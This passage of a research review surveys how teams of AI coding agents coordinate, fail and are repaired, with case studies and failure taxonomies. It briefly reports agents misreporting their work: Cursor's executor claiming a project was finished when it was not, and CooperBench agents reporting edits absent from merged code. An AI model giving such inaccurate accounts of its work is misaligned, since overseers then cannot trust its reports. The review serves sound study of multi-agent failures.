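One possible reason is that subagents start with an empty conversation. After eight hours on delta, a single GPT-6.1 Sol agent had one open item in its notes, syntax highlighting. It spent nearly all of the next hour checking that feature and passed no additional tests. Only one of the 173 failing tests involved highlighting different languages. Two new sessions that started from the same code, without the old conversation, tried many other features and passed 19 and 48 more tests in their first hour.

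New sessions made faster early progress on all three tasks with both models tested, but they ended clearly ahead only in this case. A user who wants this benefit can restart a single agent, which costs much less than a team.

The other possible reason is modularity, which also reduces the need for communication in human teams. The single GPT-5.6 Sol agent put all 7,728 lines of its delta program in one file. The team wrote 22 files, and the largest held 12% of the code. When a single agent divided its code into modules, the team had little or no advantage.

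The evidence for modularity is weaker than that for the other two explanations. The researchers didn't vary how the code was divided, and on lightningcss a single agent that put everything in one file did about as well as the team. In another test on delta, they gave a single agent the team's instructions to split the work into modules. After four hours it scored 57.6%, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary single agent and 67.9% for a team. The instructions alone therefore didn't produce most of the team's advantage.

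With Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, the main benefit of using a team was speed. In six pairs of runs on delta and solar, a team given two hours scored about as well on average as a single agent given four. A team cost about 1.8 times as much as a single agent over the first two hours, so if the single agent's spending was fairly even, two hours with a team cost about the same as four hours alone. For someone in a hurry, that is better value than the earlier results suggest, but it comes from only two hard tasks.

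### When the divided program broke

Dividing the program into modules also caused failures. One team rebuilt the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each standard library to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed information from the core about which functions were running, but the core didn't supply it and no agent was responsible for adding it. The team failed 76 tests that a single agent passed, and 69 of them needed that information. The failure over the rounding rule in Destefanis and Aste's invoices also occurred at an interface that no agent was responsible for.

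In the quinn program, one subagent's module made every client call wait 30 seconds. A single agent passed 97% of the tests on this task, and the team passed 68%. On delta, a main agent merged a subagent's branch into a 7,455-line file and left Git's conflict markers in it. The program had been passing 747 tests before the merge and no longer built afterward. In this case Git had reported the conflict, but the agent didn't finish resolving it.

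The main agent caused the failure on solar when it added a check to shared code that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every line that imports another file contains that pattern. The main agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and they all passed. When the researchers later gave the code to new sessions, each found the fault within 38 minutes by writing longer test programs.

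This kind of failure was more common than failures between subagents' modules. Lyu and colleagues traced 15 breaks in the long team runs to edits in code that many features used. Only six of these breaks involved a subagent's code, and those six accounted for 20 of the 359 tests that the teams permanently lost. This counts against the prediction that failures would concentrate at interfaces that nobody is responsible for, because the main agent was responsible for the shared code and still broke it.

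Single agents break shared code too, but the teams did more damage. With GPT-5.6 Sol, teams permanently lost about ten times as many passing tests per hour as single agents did. This may be partly because a team makes more edits in an hour. Two of the 30 long team runs ended with a program that didn't build, compared with none of the 38 single-agent runs.

### A C compiler by 16 agents

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

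The agents had no orchestrator and didn't send each other messages. Each had its own copy of the repository. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task to a shared folder and sent the change to the main repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to choose another task. An agent that finished its task merged the others' latest changes into its copy, sent its own work to the main repository and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could resolve them.

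This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. The claims couldn't prevent this because the agents all had the same task.

Carlini used GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly, to divide the work again. In a kernel of 1,000 files, for example, an agent would compile a random 50 with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, those 50 were fine. If it failed, the agent would move some of the 50 back to GCC until it found the file responsible. Each agent tested different files, so each found different bugs. Even then, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the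 agents also had to test combinations.

No person approved the agents' edits, but Carlini did much of the coordinating by designing the environment they worked in. Besides setting up the GCC comparison, he wrote tests and assigned some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicated code. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block commits that broke existing features.

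The compiler had unusually strong tests for a new program, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites. It could build Linux for three kinds of processor and large programs such as the PostgreSQL database. It still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the programs it compiled ran slower than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes an outside review by Chris Lattner, the creator of the LLVM compiler tools. Lattner called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", of the sort a strong team of undergraduates might write.

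### Cursor's browser

Cursor also began with agents of equal rank that claimed tasks for themselves. The agents waited for locks, failed to release them, or changed the shared file without holding one. Lin replaced the locks with a rule that an agent's update failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult work. They made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

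Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness. Agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and result, but they have trouble working as peers without a clear hierarchy. The C compiler is a partial exception, since most of its agents were peers. Its failing tests may explain this, because they supplied a long list of separate jobs, including the hard ones, whereas somebody would have to write such a list for a browser.

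Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several attempts to add structure. In the first, a planner wrote a plan, an executor gave tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round took as long as its slowest worker. Lin then had the executor do the planning as well, but this gave it too many jobs. It stopped launching workers, wrote code itself, and reported that the project was finished when it wasn't.

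In the final design, a planner was responsible for the whole project and wrote no code. It could give parts to other planners, which could divide them further. Each worker took one task, worked in its own copy of the repository and reported to the planner when it finished. Workers didn't communicate with each other. At first, all their changes went through an agent called the integrator, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let the workers merge their own changes.

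The system ran several hundred agents at a time for about a week and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. At that rate, other agents would add more than 300 commits while one agent worked for 20 minutes. Lin reports few conflicts but gives no count.

Cursor achieved this speed partly by accepting errors in the main code. When every commit had to be completely correct, one small mistake could stop all the work, because many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Carlini had the same problem with the kernel. Lin let some errors stand until the responsible agents fixed them, which they usually did quickly. Lin says the number of errors stayed small and steady, but that a project like this would need a final round of repairs before release.

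The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin doesn't give a dollar cost but says Cursor's experiments used trillions of tokens. People didn't intervene after the final system started running, although they had revised the instructions between earlier runs.

The browser is a weaker result than the compiler because Lin reports no test scores for it, and its million lines of code don't measure how complete it was. The code was "almost entirely runnable", and Cursor never meant outsiders to use it. Lin acknowledges two faults that matter for the claim that agents built a browser from scratch. The first version's architecture couldn't be extended into a full browser, and the agents used existing libraries for parts they could have written themselves. Lin blames both on the instructions, and a later run with a list of forbidden libraries corrected the second.

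*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares Cursor's older agent team with a newer one on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program. The newer team produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost, which Lin attributes to better coordination. This comparison is more informative than the browser project, but because both systems are teams, it doesn't show whether a team is better than a single agent.

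### Fermat's Last Theorem with 1,000 agents

The largest of these teams wrote a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents, with some direction from one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof had 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the agents produced about 6 billion output tokens.

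The first attempts had failed. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a system that stores these dependencies in a shared graph. An agent could query the graph to find statements that were ready to prove. Each statement and its proof had their own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

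*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second proof, which 1,000 agents worked on without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999. Each agent had its own virtual machine and Git branch, and a program checked proofs submitted to the main branch. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. Unlike Cursor's shared file, a database is designed to handle many simultaneous changes.

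This team finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first. It used roughly 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and its proof was a seventh as long. But its agents ran on a newer model, and people gave them a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team had to work out most of its intermediate steps itself, so these improvements can't be credited to the larger team. During the run, the only prompts were 19 automatic messages to the lead about the time remaining.

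Proofs are also unusually easy to combine. If agent A proves a lemma, agent B can use it after reading only the statement, and A can later replace the proof without affecting B's work. The signature of an ordinary function such as `price(age)` doesn't show whether the result includes the booking fee, so two agents can make different assumptions and the program will still run. If B relies on something that A's lemma doesn't state, Lean immediately reports an error, which catches most of what would otherwise be semantic conflicts. The agents can still duplicate work or prove a statement that doesn't mean what people intended, but the second team had less room for the latter mistake because people had supplied the main statements.

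### What these projects show without a comparison

| Project | Agents | Duration | Cost | What people did | How the result was checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote tests, redivided the work, assigned special jobs | Test suites, comparison with GCC, compiling large programs |
| Browser | Hundreds at a time | About 1 week | Trillions of tokens across Cursor's experiments | Wrote and revised the instructions | No test scores reported |
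| First Fermat proof | Dozens | 11 days | About 6 billion output tokens | Gave some direction | Lean |
| Second Fermat proof | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | Supplied statements, definitions and 47 lemmas | Lean |

Individual successes show what teams of agents can do, but not how often they succeed. Sixteen agents have written a compiler that builds Linux, and a thousand have produced a valid proof without losing track of it. Companies are more likely to publish their successes, and even these accounts mention failed attempts. Before Anthropic gave each agent its own machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of its runs with 100 agents because the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

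A team's success doesn't show that the team was necessary, since a single agent with the same tests and budget might have done as well. Lyu and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility for smaller programs. But the single agents in their long runs typically wrote 4,000 to 8,000 lines, so the results may not apply to a program of 100,000 lines.

The builders' descriptions of failures are more useful evidence about coordination. Cursor and Carlini both saw many agents converge on one fault, even though they used different models, programs and ways of assigning work. Their explanations of what fixed the problem are less certain, because they often changed several things at once. Cursor changed both models and agent roles while developing its system, so the planners may not account for all of the improvement.

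The strongest reason to use a team on a very large program is that it finishes sooner. Sixteen agents worked on the compiler for two weeks, which is up to 224 days of working time, so a single agent working at the same speed could have needed more than seven months. For the second Fermat proof, it could have needed more than three years. These are upper limits, because a single agent wouldn't have lost time to waiting for others, duplicating their work and repairing conflicts. But even if half of the teams' time was wasted, a single agent would still have needed more than three months for the compiler and a year and a half for the proof.

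## Planning, isolation and shared editing as remedies

The companies that built whole programs with teams of agents often changed several safeguards at once, so it's unclear from their accounts which ones worked. Other researchers have tested individual remedies, such as scheduling work in advance, checking branches before they merge, and letting agents edit one shared copy. These remedies can greatly reduce textual conflicts, but there is weaker evidence that they prevent semantic ones. The clearest evidence for that comes from tests in which somebody knew beforehand how the tasks would interact.

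### A manager, worktrees and tests

In CAID, Geng and Neubig's system, a manager divides a job among engineers in separate worktrees and merges their finished work. The manager reads the code's import statements and tests to see which files depend on each other, then assigns heavily interdependent files to the same engineer.

Before committing, each engineer runs the tests that use the files it changed. These tests catch many faults in the engineer's own part, but they run before the merge, so they can miss a clash with work another engineer merged in the meantime. Some tasks also have no ready-made tests.

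The table compares CAID with a single agent. The last two columns show CAID's cost and running time relative to the single agent's.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | CAID | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
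| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 percentage points in the abstract both come from MiniMax 2.5, the weakest of the three models when working alone. On PaperBench, a single MiniMax agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers, so much of the gain came from producing work that could earn any marks at all. The other two models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points.

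CAID was slower than a single agent in all six comparisons. Geng and Neubig attribute this partly to merging, which is still done one commit at a time. They also doubled the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, which helped little or not at all. A single agent might still do better with more work, because on PaperBench the Sonnet agent stopped after an average of 67 steps, short of either limit. Lyu and colleagues also found that single agents stopped soon after their own checks passed, and that telling them to check more could sometimes recover part of a team's advantage with few extra resources.

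The results also depend on how well the manager divides the work. On minitorch, a machine learning library, one run passed 34.3% of the tests and another 8.7%. In the worse run, the manager never assigned a file that much of the library depended on. On simpy, a simulation library, the pass rate fell from 92.1% with four engineers to 44.3% with eight. The manager of the larger team had given several engineers different functions in the same file, and separate worktrees couldn't make up for that.

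### Scheduling around conflicts

Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, treats coordination as a scheduling problem, much as Cassandra did for human programmers. Muku's planner starts with a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. It then applies three rules:

- If two tasks would change the same file, the first task on the list owns the file, and the agent with the other task has to put its work elsewhere.
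- If one task relies on an interface that another will change, its agent learns the new form in advance, and its work merges second.
- Tasks that still need the same file go into separate batches. Tasks in the same batch can run at once.

In the ticket-price example, the planner would tell agent B that `price` is about to require a day, so B could write its group-booking code to supply one. Agent A's change would merge first.

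Muku's benchmark, NP-Bench, tests agents with no coordination, with a detector that warns an agent when a teammate changes something relevant, and with the planner. In nine scripted scenarios, agents succeeded in one without coordination, four with the detector and all nine with the planner. Merge conflicts fell from 13 without coordination to 12 with the detector and zero with the planner.

The detector can't flag an edit until an agent has made it. The warning can still arrive in time if the second agent starts later, but when both are writing at once, the second agent has usually made its own edit by then. When eight scripted agents rewrote the same file simultaneously, there were seven conflicts with or without the detector.

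The score of nine out of nine is less impressive than it looks, because the scripted agents always made the right edit if the planner had reassigned them, and changes confined to different files are expected to merge. The scripts confirm that the planner's logic works, but not that real agents would follow its instructions.

Muku also tested live agents. In one task, agent A replaced the invoice field `amount`, in dollars, with `amountCents`, while agent B wrote code that added up invoices. The two changes merged cleanly, but the total was wrong unless B used the new field. With the planner, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, GPT-5-Codex in all 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3 of 5. All runs without coordination failed, as did all runs with the detector.

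This is good evidence that advance information can prevent a semantic conflict, but it doesn't show that scheduling was responsible. The planner told B exactly how the field would change, while the detector warned only that a teammate might be editing something. Muku acknowledges that a detailed but late warning still needs testing. In STALE, where agents received an exact description of the other change before they started, 82% of runs succeeded without any schedule.

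### How much parallel time does a planner give up?

NP-Bench doesn't report how long the planned work took. In the worst case, the planner gives up all the benefit of parallel work. Eight ten-minute tasks that must all change the same file take 80 minutes one after another, instead of 10 at once. If the agents can put their work in new files, they may lose almost no time. In a test with a shared file, all five live agents put their work in new files and left the owned file alone. Agents can also work on both sides of a changing interface at the same time, but only if somebody settles its new form before they start.

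The best available estimate comes from a simulation by Subramanian and colleagues, which replayed 19,397 agent pull requests from 97 repositories and delayed some of them so that requests changing the same file wouldn't overlap:

| Rule for starting work | Overlaps avoided | Extra time to finish everything |
|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 100% | 167% |
| Delay overlapping requests, with perfect knowledge of their files | 100% | 33% |
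| Delay requests that a model predicts will overlap | 92% | 65% |

All the figures are medians across repositories. They suggest that a planner that has to guess the files may lose about twice as much time as one that knows them. However, pull requests can stay open long after an agent has finished writing, so these percentages may not apply to an agent's working time. Much of the waiting was probably unnecessary, because only about a fifth of the pairs of merged requests that shared a source file had a textual conflict.

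Predicting which files a request will touch is difficult. A language model was given the titles and descriptions of two pairs of requests, one that would share a file and one that wouldn't. It ranked the right pair as riskier about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Muku avoided this problem by using handwritten file lists, so the planner's results assume information that most projects don't have when the work begins.

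### Trial merges

A project can also let the agents work freely and check their branches before merging them. Subramanian and colleagues recommend trial merges, which show definitively whether branches have textual conflicts but don't build or run the program.

The researchers also trained models to predict which pairs would conflict, so that a project could check the riskiest first. On 497 pairs from repositories that the models hadn't seen, checking the riskiest third found 81% to 83% of the 117 conflicts. A simple rule ranked the pairs nearly as well. It flags a pair if both branches contain changes to the same file since their common ancestor, including changes merged from other people. The rule flagged 95% of the conflicts and about a fifth of the clean pairs.

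Those inherited changes are essential. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the files that each pull request had edited itself, it caught 92% of the conflicts between requests that shared a file, but only 2 of the 79 conflicts between requests that didn't.

Predicting textual conflicts isn't worth the trouble, because a trial merge usually takes a fraction of a second. Subramanian and colleagues agree and advise checking every pair. Prediction could be useful for slower checks. If building and testing a pair takes ten minutes, checking all 45 pairs formed by ten pull requests takes seven and a half hours, while checking only the riskiest third takes two and a half. But the study didn't test this, and its models were trained to predict textual conflicts. They might poorly rank the pairs that merge cleanly, which are the ones that most need a build and tests.

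### Editing one shared copy

Worktrees keep agents' unfinished edits apart, whereas shared editing shows each agent the others' edits almost immediately. Shared editing relies on a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a way of storing a document so that separately edited copies can always be combined. Every character has a permanent identifier, and edits refer to these identifiers instead of line numbers, so an instruction such as "insert a 3 after this character" has the same meaning whatever else has changed. Every copy ends up with the same text, even if the edits arrive in different orders.

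Even when every copy has the same text, that text can be wrong. Suppose the code contains `fee = 2`, and agent A replaces the 2 with a 3 while agent B replaces it with a 1. Both edits delete the 2, and both new digits survive, so every copy ends up with the same line, either `fee = 31` or `fee = 13`. Git would have reported a conflict, but the CRDT produces a valid program with a fee that neither agent intended.

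In CodeCRDT, Pugachev used shared editing to coordinate up to five agents without messages. Each agent claimed a placeholder in the code, filled it in and watched what the others wrote. No merge failed. Parallel agents were 21% faster than agents working in sequence at building a tic-tac-toe game, but 39% slower at building a program that animates algorithms. On the second task they also wrote nearly three times as much code, which may explain much of the delay.

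*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) added explicit claims to shared editing. Before writing to a file, an agent asks to claim it. If another agent already holds the file, the system refuses the claim, and the agent that asked is supposed to choose a different file. Agents can also message the whole group and look up who has claimed what. The claims are advisory, so an agent can still edit a file it hasn't claimed.

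The main test was a financial ledger of at least 15 files, which agents had ten minutes to write. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the code from 0 to 1. When the same model had also written the code, the average scores were:

| Arrangement | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32 | 0.544 |
| Two agents in separate copies, keeping the later version of each file | 12 | 0.456 |
| Two agents, shared editing only | 11 | 0.575 |
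| Two agents, shared editing and instructions to collaborate | 7 | 0.588 |
| Two agents, full AgentRoom | 14 | 0.669 |

All the pairs used roughly the same computing time, about twice as much as the single agent. Full AgentRoom did significantly better than separate copies (p = 0.003). However, the separate copies were a weak alternative because nobody divided the task, and when both agents had written a file with the same name, one version replaced the other. A manager with Git worktrees would have avoided much of that loss, so the result doesn't show that shared editing is better than worktrees.

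Cho and Lee conclude that explicit coordination matters more than shared editing. The evidence for this is weak. Scores rose from 0.588 to 0.669 when agents got the claiming and messaging tools, but the improvement could be due to chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, shared editing alone scored 0.657 and full AgentRoom scored 0.662.

AgentRoom's clearest benefit was that fewer runs ended with almost no code. Across four tasks and three models, single agents gave up early in 40 of 131 runs (31%) and pairs in 5 of 94 (5%). But a second agent gives a run another chance to succeed, even without coordination. If each agent independently gave up 31% of the time, both would give up in about 9% of runs, so the extra chance alone would account for most of the improvement.

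The project's web page, *AgentRoom* (2026), describes a much larger early result that the researchers withdrew. Their scoring had rewarded programs for having more files and lines, and a bug had prevented the agents from sharing edits. They now claim better reliability rather than a large gain in quality. The average score fell to 0.553 with three agents and 0.489 with four.

It is also unclear how well AgentRoom prevents semantic conflicts. Cho and Lee report none in their main runs, but the conflict measure they describe counts how often an automatic check found unbalanced brackets. That check would accept a line such as `fee = 31` even if the value were wrong, because the line has no unbalanced brackets.

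### Dividing ownership

Claims settle who may edit a file, but somebody still has to decide what each agent is responsible for. Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, compared ten ways of doing this in a benchmark called MSEval. Teams of about four agents built ten web applications from written requirements, including a messaging app, an online shop and a live classroom. An automated grader tested each application and gave the team feedback for up to three rounds. These are the average best scores out of 100 across three models:

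| Arrangement | How the agents divided the work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests first | One agent wrote acceptance tests before the others wrote features | 83.3 |
| Rotation | Agents swapped roles each round and left notes for their successors | 83.3 |
| Feature owners | Each agent built whole features, from the screen to the database | 82.5 |
| Pipeline | An architect, two programmers and a tester worked in turn | 81.9 |
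| Manager | One agent planned and reviewed, and the others wrote code | 81.6 |
| Competition | Two teams built everything, and the better version won | 81.5 |
| Open task list | Agents claimed tasks from a shared list | 79.3 |
| Adversarial tester | One agent tried to break what the others built | 77.1 |
| Layer owners | Two agents wrote the user interface and two the server code | 76.9 |
| Open-source review | Changes went in only after a reviewer approved them | 73.5 |

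The top six are within two points of each other, and their order could easily change because most combinations of project, model and arrangement had only one run. According to the abstract, heavy managerial oversight degrades performance, but the manager arrangement scored almost the same as the pipeline.

The best arrangement depended on the project. Layer owners scored highest (96.3) on a permissions management system with a clear interface between the two layers. They scored lowest (57.2) on a system for tracking company equipment, where one action had to change several parts of the program and no agent was responsible for all of them. Feature owners scored 82.4 on the same project. This fits the earlier evidence that unowned interfaces cause failures.

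Writing tests first is a plausible remedy for semantic conflicts, because all the agents then work towards the same definition of correct behaviour. However, the comparison may overstate its benefit, because the grader derived its checks from the same requirements that the agents used to write their tests.

Parallel work saved little time. The pipeline, in which agents mostly worked one after another, reached its best score after an average of 145 minutes, while feature owners, who all worked at once, took 131 minutes. Ren and colleagues didn't test an agent working alone, so their results can help in choosing between teams but don't show whether a team was worth using.

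### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Conflicts it can prevent | Price | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAID | Overwriting, textual conflicts if the manager divides the work well, and some faults that tests cover | 1.7 to 4.3 times the cost of one agent, and 1.2 to 2.5 times the time | Live models on 36 tasks |
| Muku's planner | Textual conflicts, plus build and semantic conflicts over interfaces known in advance | Waiting time, which Muku didn't measure, and the work of listing files and interfaces | Nine scripted scenarios and a few live tasks |
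| Trial merges | Textual conflicts, before they reach the main code | A fraction of a second per pair, plus repairs | Replays of old pull requests, without live agents |
| AgentRoom | Overwriting and failed merges, but not incompatible edits | About twice the computing time of one agent | Live models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the code, including its own |
| Tests first, from MSEval | Semantic conflicts that the tests cover | About as much time as other teams | Live models on ten projects, without a single-agent comparison |

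None of these studies compared the remedies on the same tasks. A project could combine several, for example by planning the work, using worktrees, running trial merges and then testing the combined code.

Planning, trial merges and file claims could still fail to prevent the outdated price in STALE's opening example. Once agent A added its cache, every price update also had to delete the saved copy. A planner couldn't have listed that rule before A introduced it, and a trial merge would have shown no conflicts. Claims wouldn't have helped if the bulk update was in another file. To prevent the failure, agent B would have had to see A's change and realise what it meant for the bulk update, or somebody would have had to test both features together.

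## How the failures have been classified

A trial merge finds textual conflicts but misses an outdated price, so choosing a remedy requires knowing which kinds of failure a team of agents produces. Several research groups have read records of failed runs and sorted the failures into types. MAST classifies failures in many kinds of agent teams, while CooperBench and ParallACT classify failures among coding agents. The three can label the same failure differently, because MAST and CooperBench mostly describe how the agents behaved and ParallACT describes what happened to their code.

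### How researchers build a taxonomy

Researchers start with traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote, ran and sent to each other. They read the traces without a fixed list of categories and write a short description of each failure, a method called open coding. They group similar descriptions and define each group. Several annotators label the same traces independently, discuss their disagreements, revise the definitions and repeat the process. Once the definitions are stable, a language model can label many more traces, and the researchers compare a sample of its labels with human labels.

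The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because annotators who nearly always choose the same common label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In ParallACT, Mediratta and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the agents' conversations, and its labels matched a person's on 90% of a sample of 30. The kappa was only 0.67, which implies that about 70% agreement was expected by chance.

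For a taxonomy to be useful, annotators should agree on its labels, and different labels should point to different remedies. A label such as "bad teamwork" wouldn't help a developer decide what to change, even if annotators agreed on it perfectly.

### MAST

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed MAST from 150 traces of agent teams, some of which wrote software. After three rounds of labelling and discussion, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model then matched the experts' labels 94% of the time (kappa 0.77). When people applied the definitions to systems that hadn't been used to develop them, kappa was 0.79. These are the frequencies across 1,642 traces:

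| Category | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
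| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels, not of the runs. They also overstate how often the agents failed to coordinate, because the largest mode in the second category, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone. Ignoring another agent's input and withholding information, which require a second agent, together make up less than 3% of the labels.

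MAST's frequencies are mostly of historical interest, because they come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they still appear in newer work. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports exactly the same three category shares for its own runs, which suggests that it copied them from MAST.

The definitions have held up better. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), two sets of labels for newer runs agreed on the main failure mode 87.5% of the time. Agreement was lower in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where three annotators chose a main category from four based on MAST. Their kappa was 0.62, even though they had practised on labelled examples. In 74% of cases, all three picked the same step as the earliest point for a repair. MAST's kappa of 0.88 may therefore be partly due to its annotators having worked out the definitions together.

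### CooperBench's symptoms and causes

Khatua and colleagues distinguished the observable symptoms of a failure from its causes, which a reader has to infer. They identified ten symptoms by reading failed runs and then had GPT-5 label the rest. People who independently labelled 50 of these runs agreed with GPT-5 on 48.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Work overlap | B added A's feature despite a warning, and B's faulty version survived the merge |
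| Divergent architecture | B rewrote a class, and A's additions to it disappeared in a clean merge |
| Repetition | A reported the same finished edit twice |
| Unresponsiveness | A asked which approach B preferred, and B never answered |
| Unverifiable claims | A said a setting was in place, but B couldn't see A's branch |
| Broken commitment | A said it had added two parameters, but the merged code had one |
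| Dependency access | The agents sent no messages, and their merged modules couldn't load because of a circular import |
| Placeholder misuse | A marked where B should insert code, and B connected it another way |
| Parameter flow | A changed a function to take a list of files, but B's code still expected one |
| Timing dependency | The agents agreed to rotate an image before cropping it, but the merged code never rotated it |

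Some of these labels overlap. In the examples of divergent architecture, broken commitment and timing dependency, the merged program is missing code that one agent had promised or written, so the label depends on which part of the conversation the annotator considers most important. Repetition (frequency 14.7%) is a different sort of problem, because sending the same message twice can't break a program by itself.

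To find the causes, the researchers read 50 failed runs by hand:

- **Wrong expectations of the partner (42%).** One agent explained what it was doing, and the other carried on as if it weren't. In one run, both agents announced their plans for a set of shared filters, but A wrote its code as if B's part wouldn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at the start of a function and later reported that it had done so. The check was missing from the merged code.
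- **Communication (26%).** An agent asked its partner to choose between two approaches and got no reply, so they continued with assumptions that might not be compatible.

With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 29% to 56% for wrong expectations and 16% to 40% for communication, so the order could be different in a larger sample.

### ParallACT's error analysis

Mediratta and colleagues also read the failed runs, but for contradictory tasks they based the main distinction on test results. If an agent's change failed its own tests, they called it a competence failure. If both changes passed alone but no way of merging them passed the combined tests, they called it an integration failure. This requires much less judgement from the annotator than deciding whether an agent had wrong expectations.

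When Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel on contradictory tasks, 58% of the failures were integration failures, and 98% of those had a Git conflict. The Git conflicts are unsurprising, given how the researchers chose these tasks. In complementary tasks, the most common failure was an inconsistency between changes that merged cleanly (53%).

By contrast, in 92% of single agents' failures, the code didn't match what the tests required, for example because it returned the wrong value. Calling these "competence" failures may be too harsh, because single agents solved nearly all the contradictory tasks once they could run the tests. Many of their failures probably came from not knowing exactly what the tests required.

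The rule can also mislabel failures when agents divide the work differently. When Opus 4.8 agents knew each other's requests, their changes passed their own tests less often than those of unaware agents (56% versus 68% for agent A, and 70% versus 92% for agent B). But joint success rose sharply, probably because some agents had left part of their task to their partner. If such a pair failed, the rule could label it a competence failure even though the agents had misunderstood who would do what.

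### One failure under three taxonomies

Suppose agent A has to make the ticket program calculate prices in cents, and agent B has to add receipts:

```
def price(age):              # agent A: now returns cents
print("$", price(34))        # agent B: expects dollars
```

A tells B about the change and asks whether the receipts can handle it. B doesn't answer and prints the number as dollars. Each change passes its own tests and Git merges them, but the receipt for a 12-dollar ticket says $1200. The table compares this failure with one in which the agents write the same code but have no way to communicate:

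| Taxonomy | B ignored A's message | No messages were possible |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Ignored another agent's input, plus incomplete verification | Incomplete verification |
| CooperBench, symptom | Parameter flow or unresponsiveness | Probably no coordination failure |
| CooperBench, cause | Wrong expectations or communication | None fits well |
| ParallACT | Integration failure | Integration failure |

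ParallACT's label stays the same because the final program is identical in both cases. The label records that the parts don't fit together, but not why B expected dollars. CooperBench's labels change because its rules require evidence from the conversation. If the only evidence is in the code or an error message, the annotator has to call the failure an implementation problem, even though each agent's code works alone.

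The labels also suggest different remedies, such as making agents respond to messages for "ignored another agent's input" and testing the merged receipts for "incomplete verification". A project could start with ParallACT's distinction, which needs only test results, and read the agents' conversations when each change passes its tests on its own.

### Matching failures with checks

This table combines failure types from the three taxonomies with findings from earlier research on human programmers. Some of those findings are parallels rather than predictions.

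| Failure | Visible sign | Finding about people | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping edits | Git reports a conflict | Brun and colleagues found textual conflicts in 16% of merges | Trial merge |
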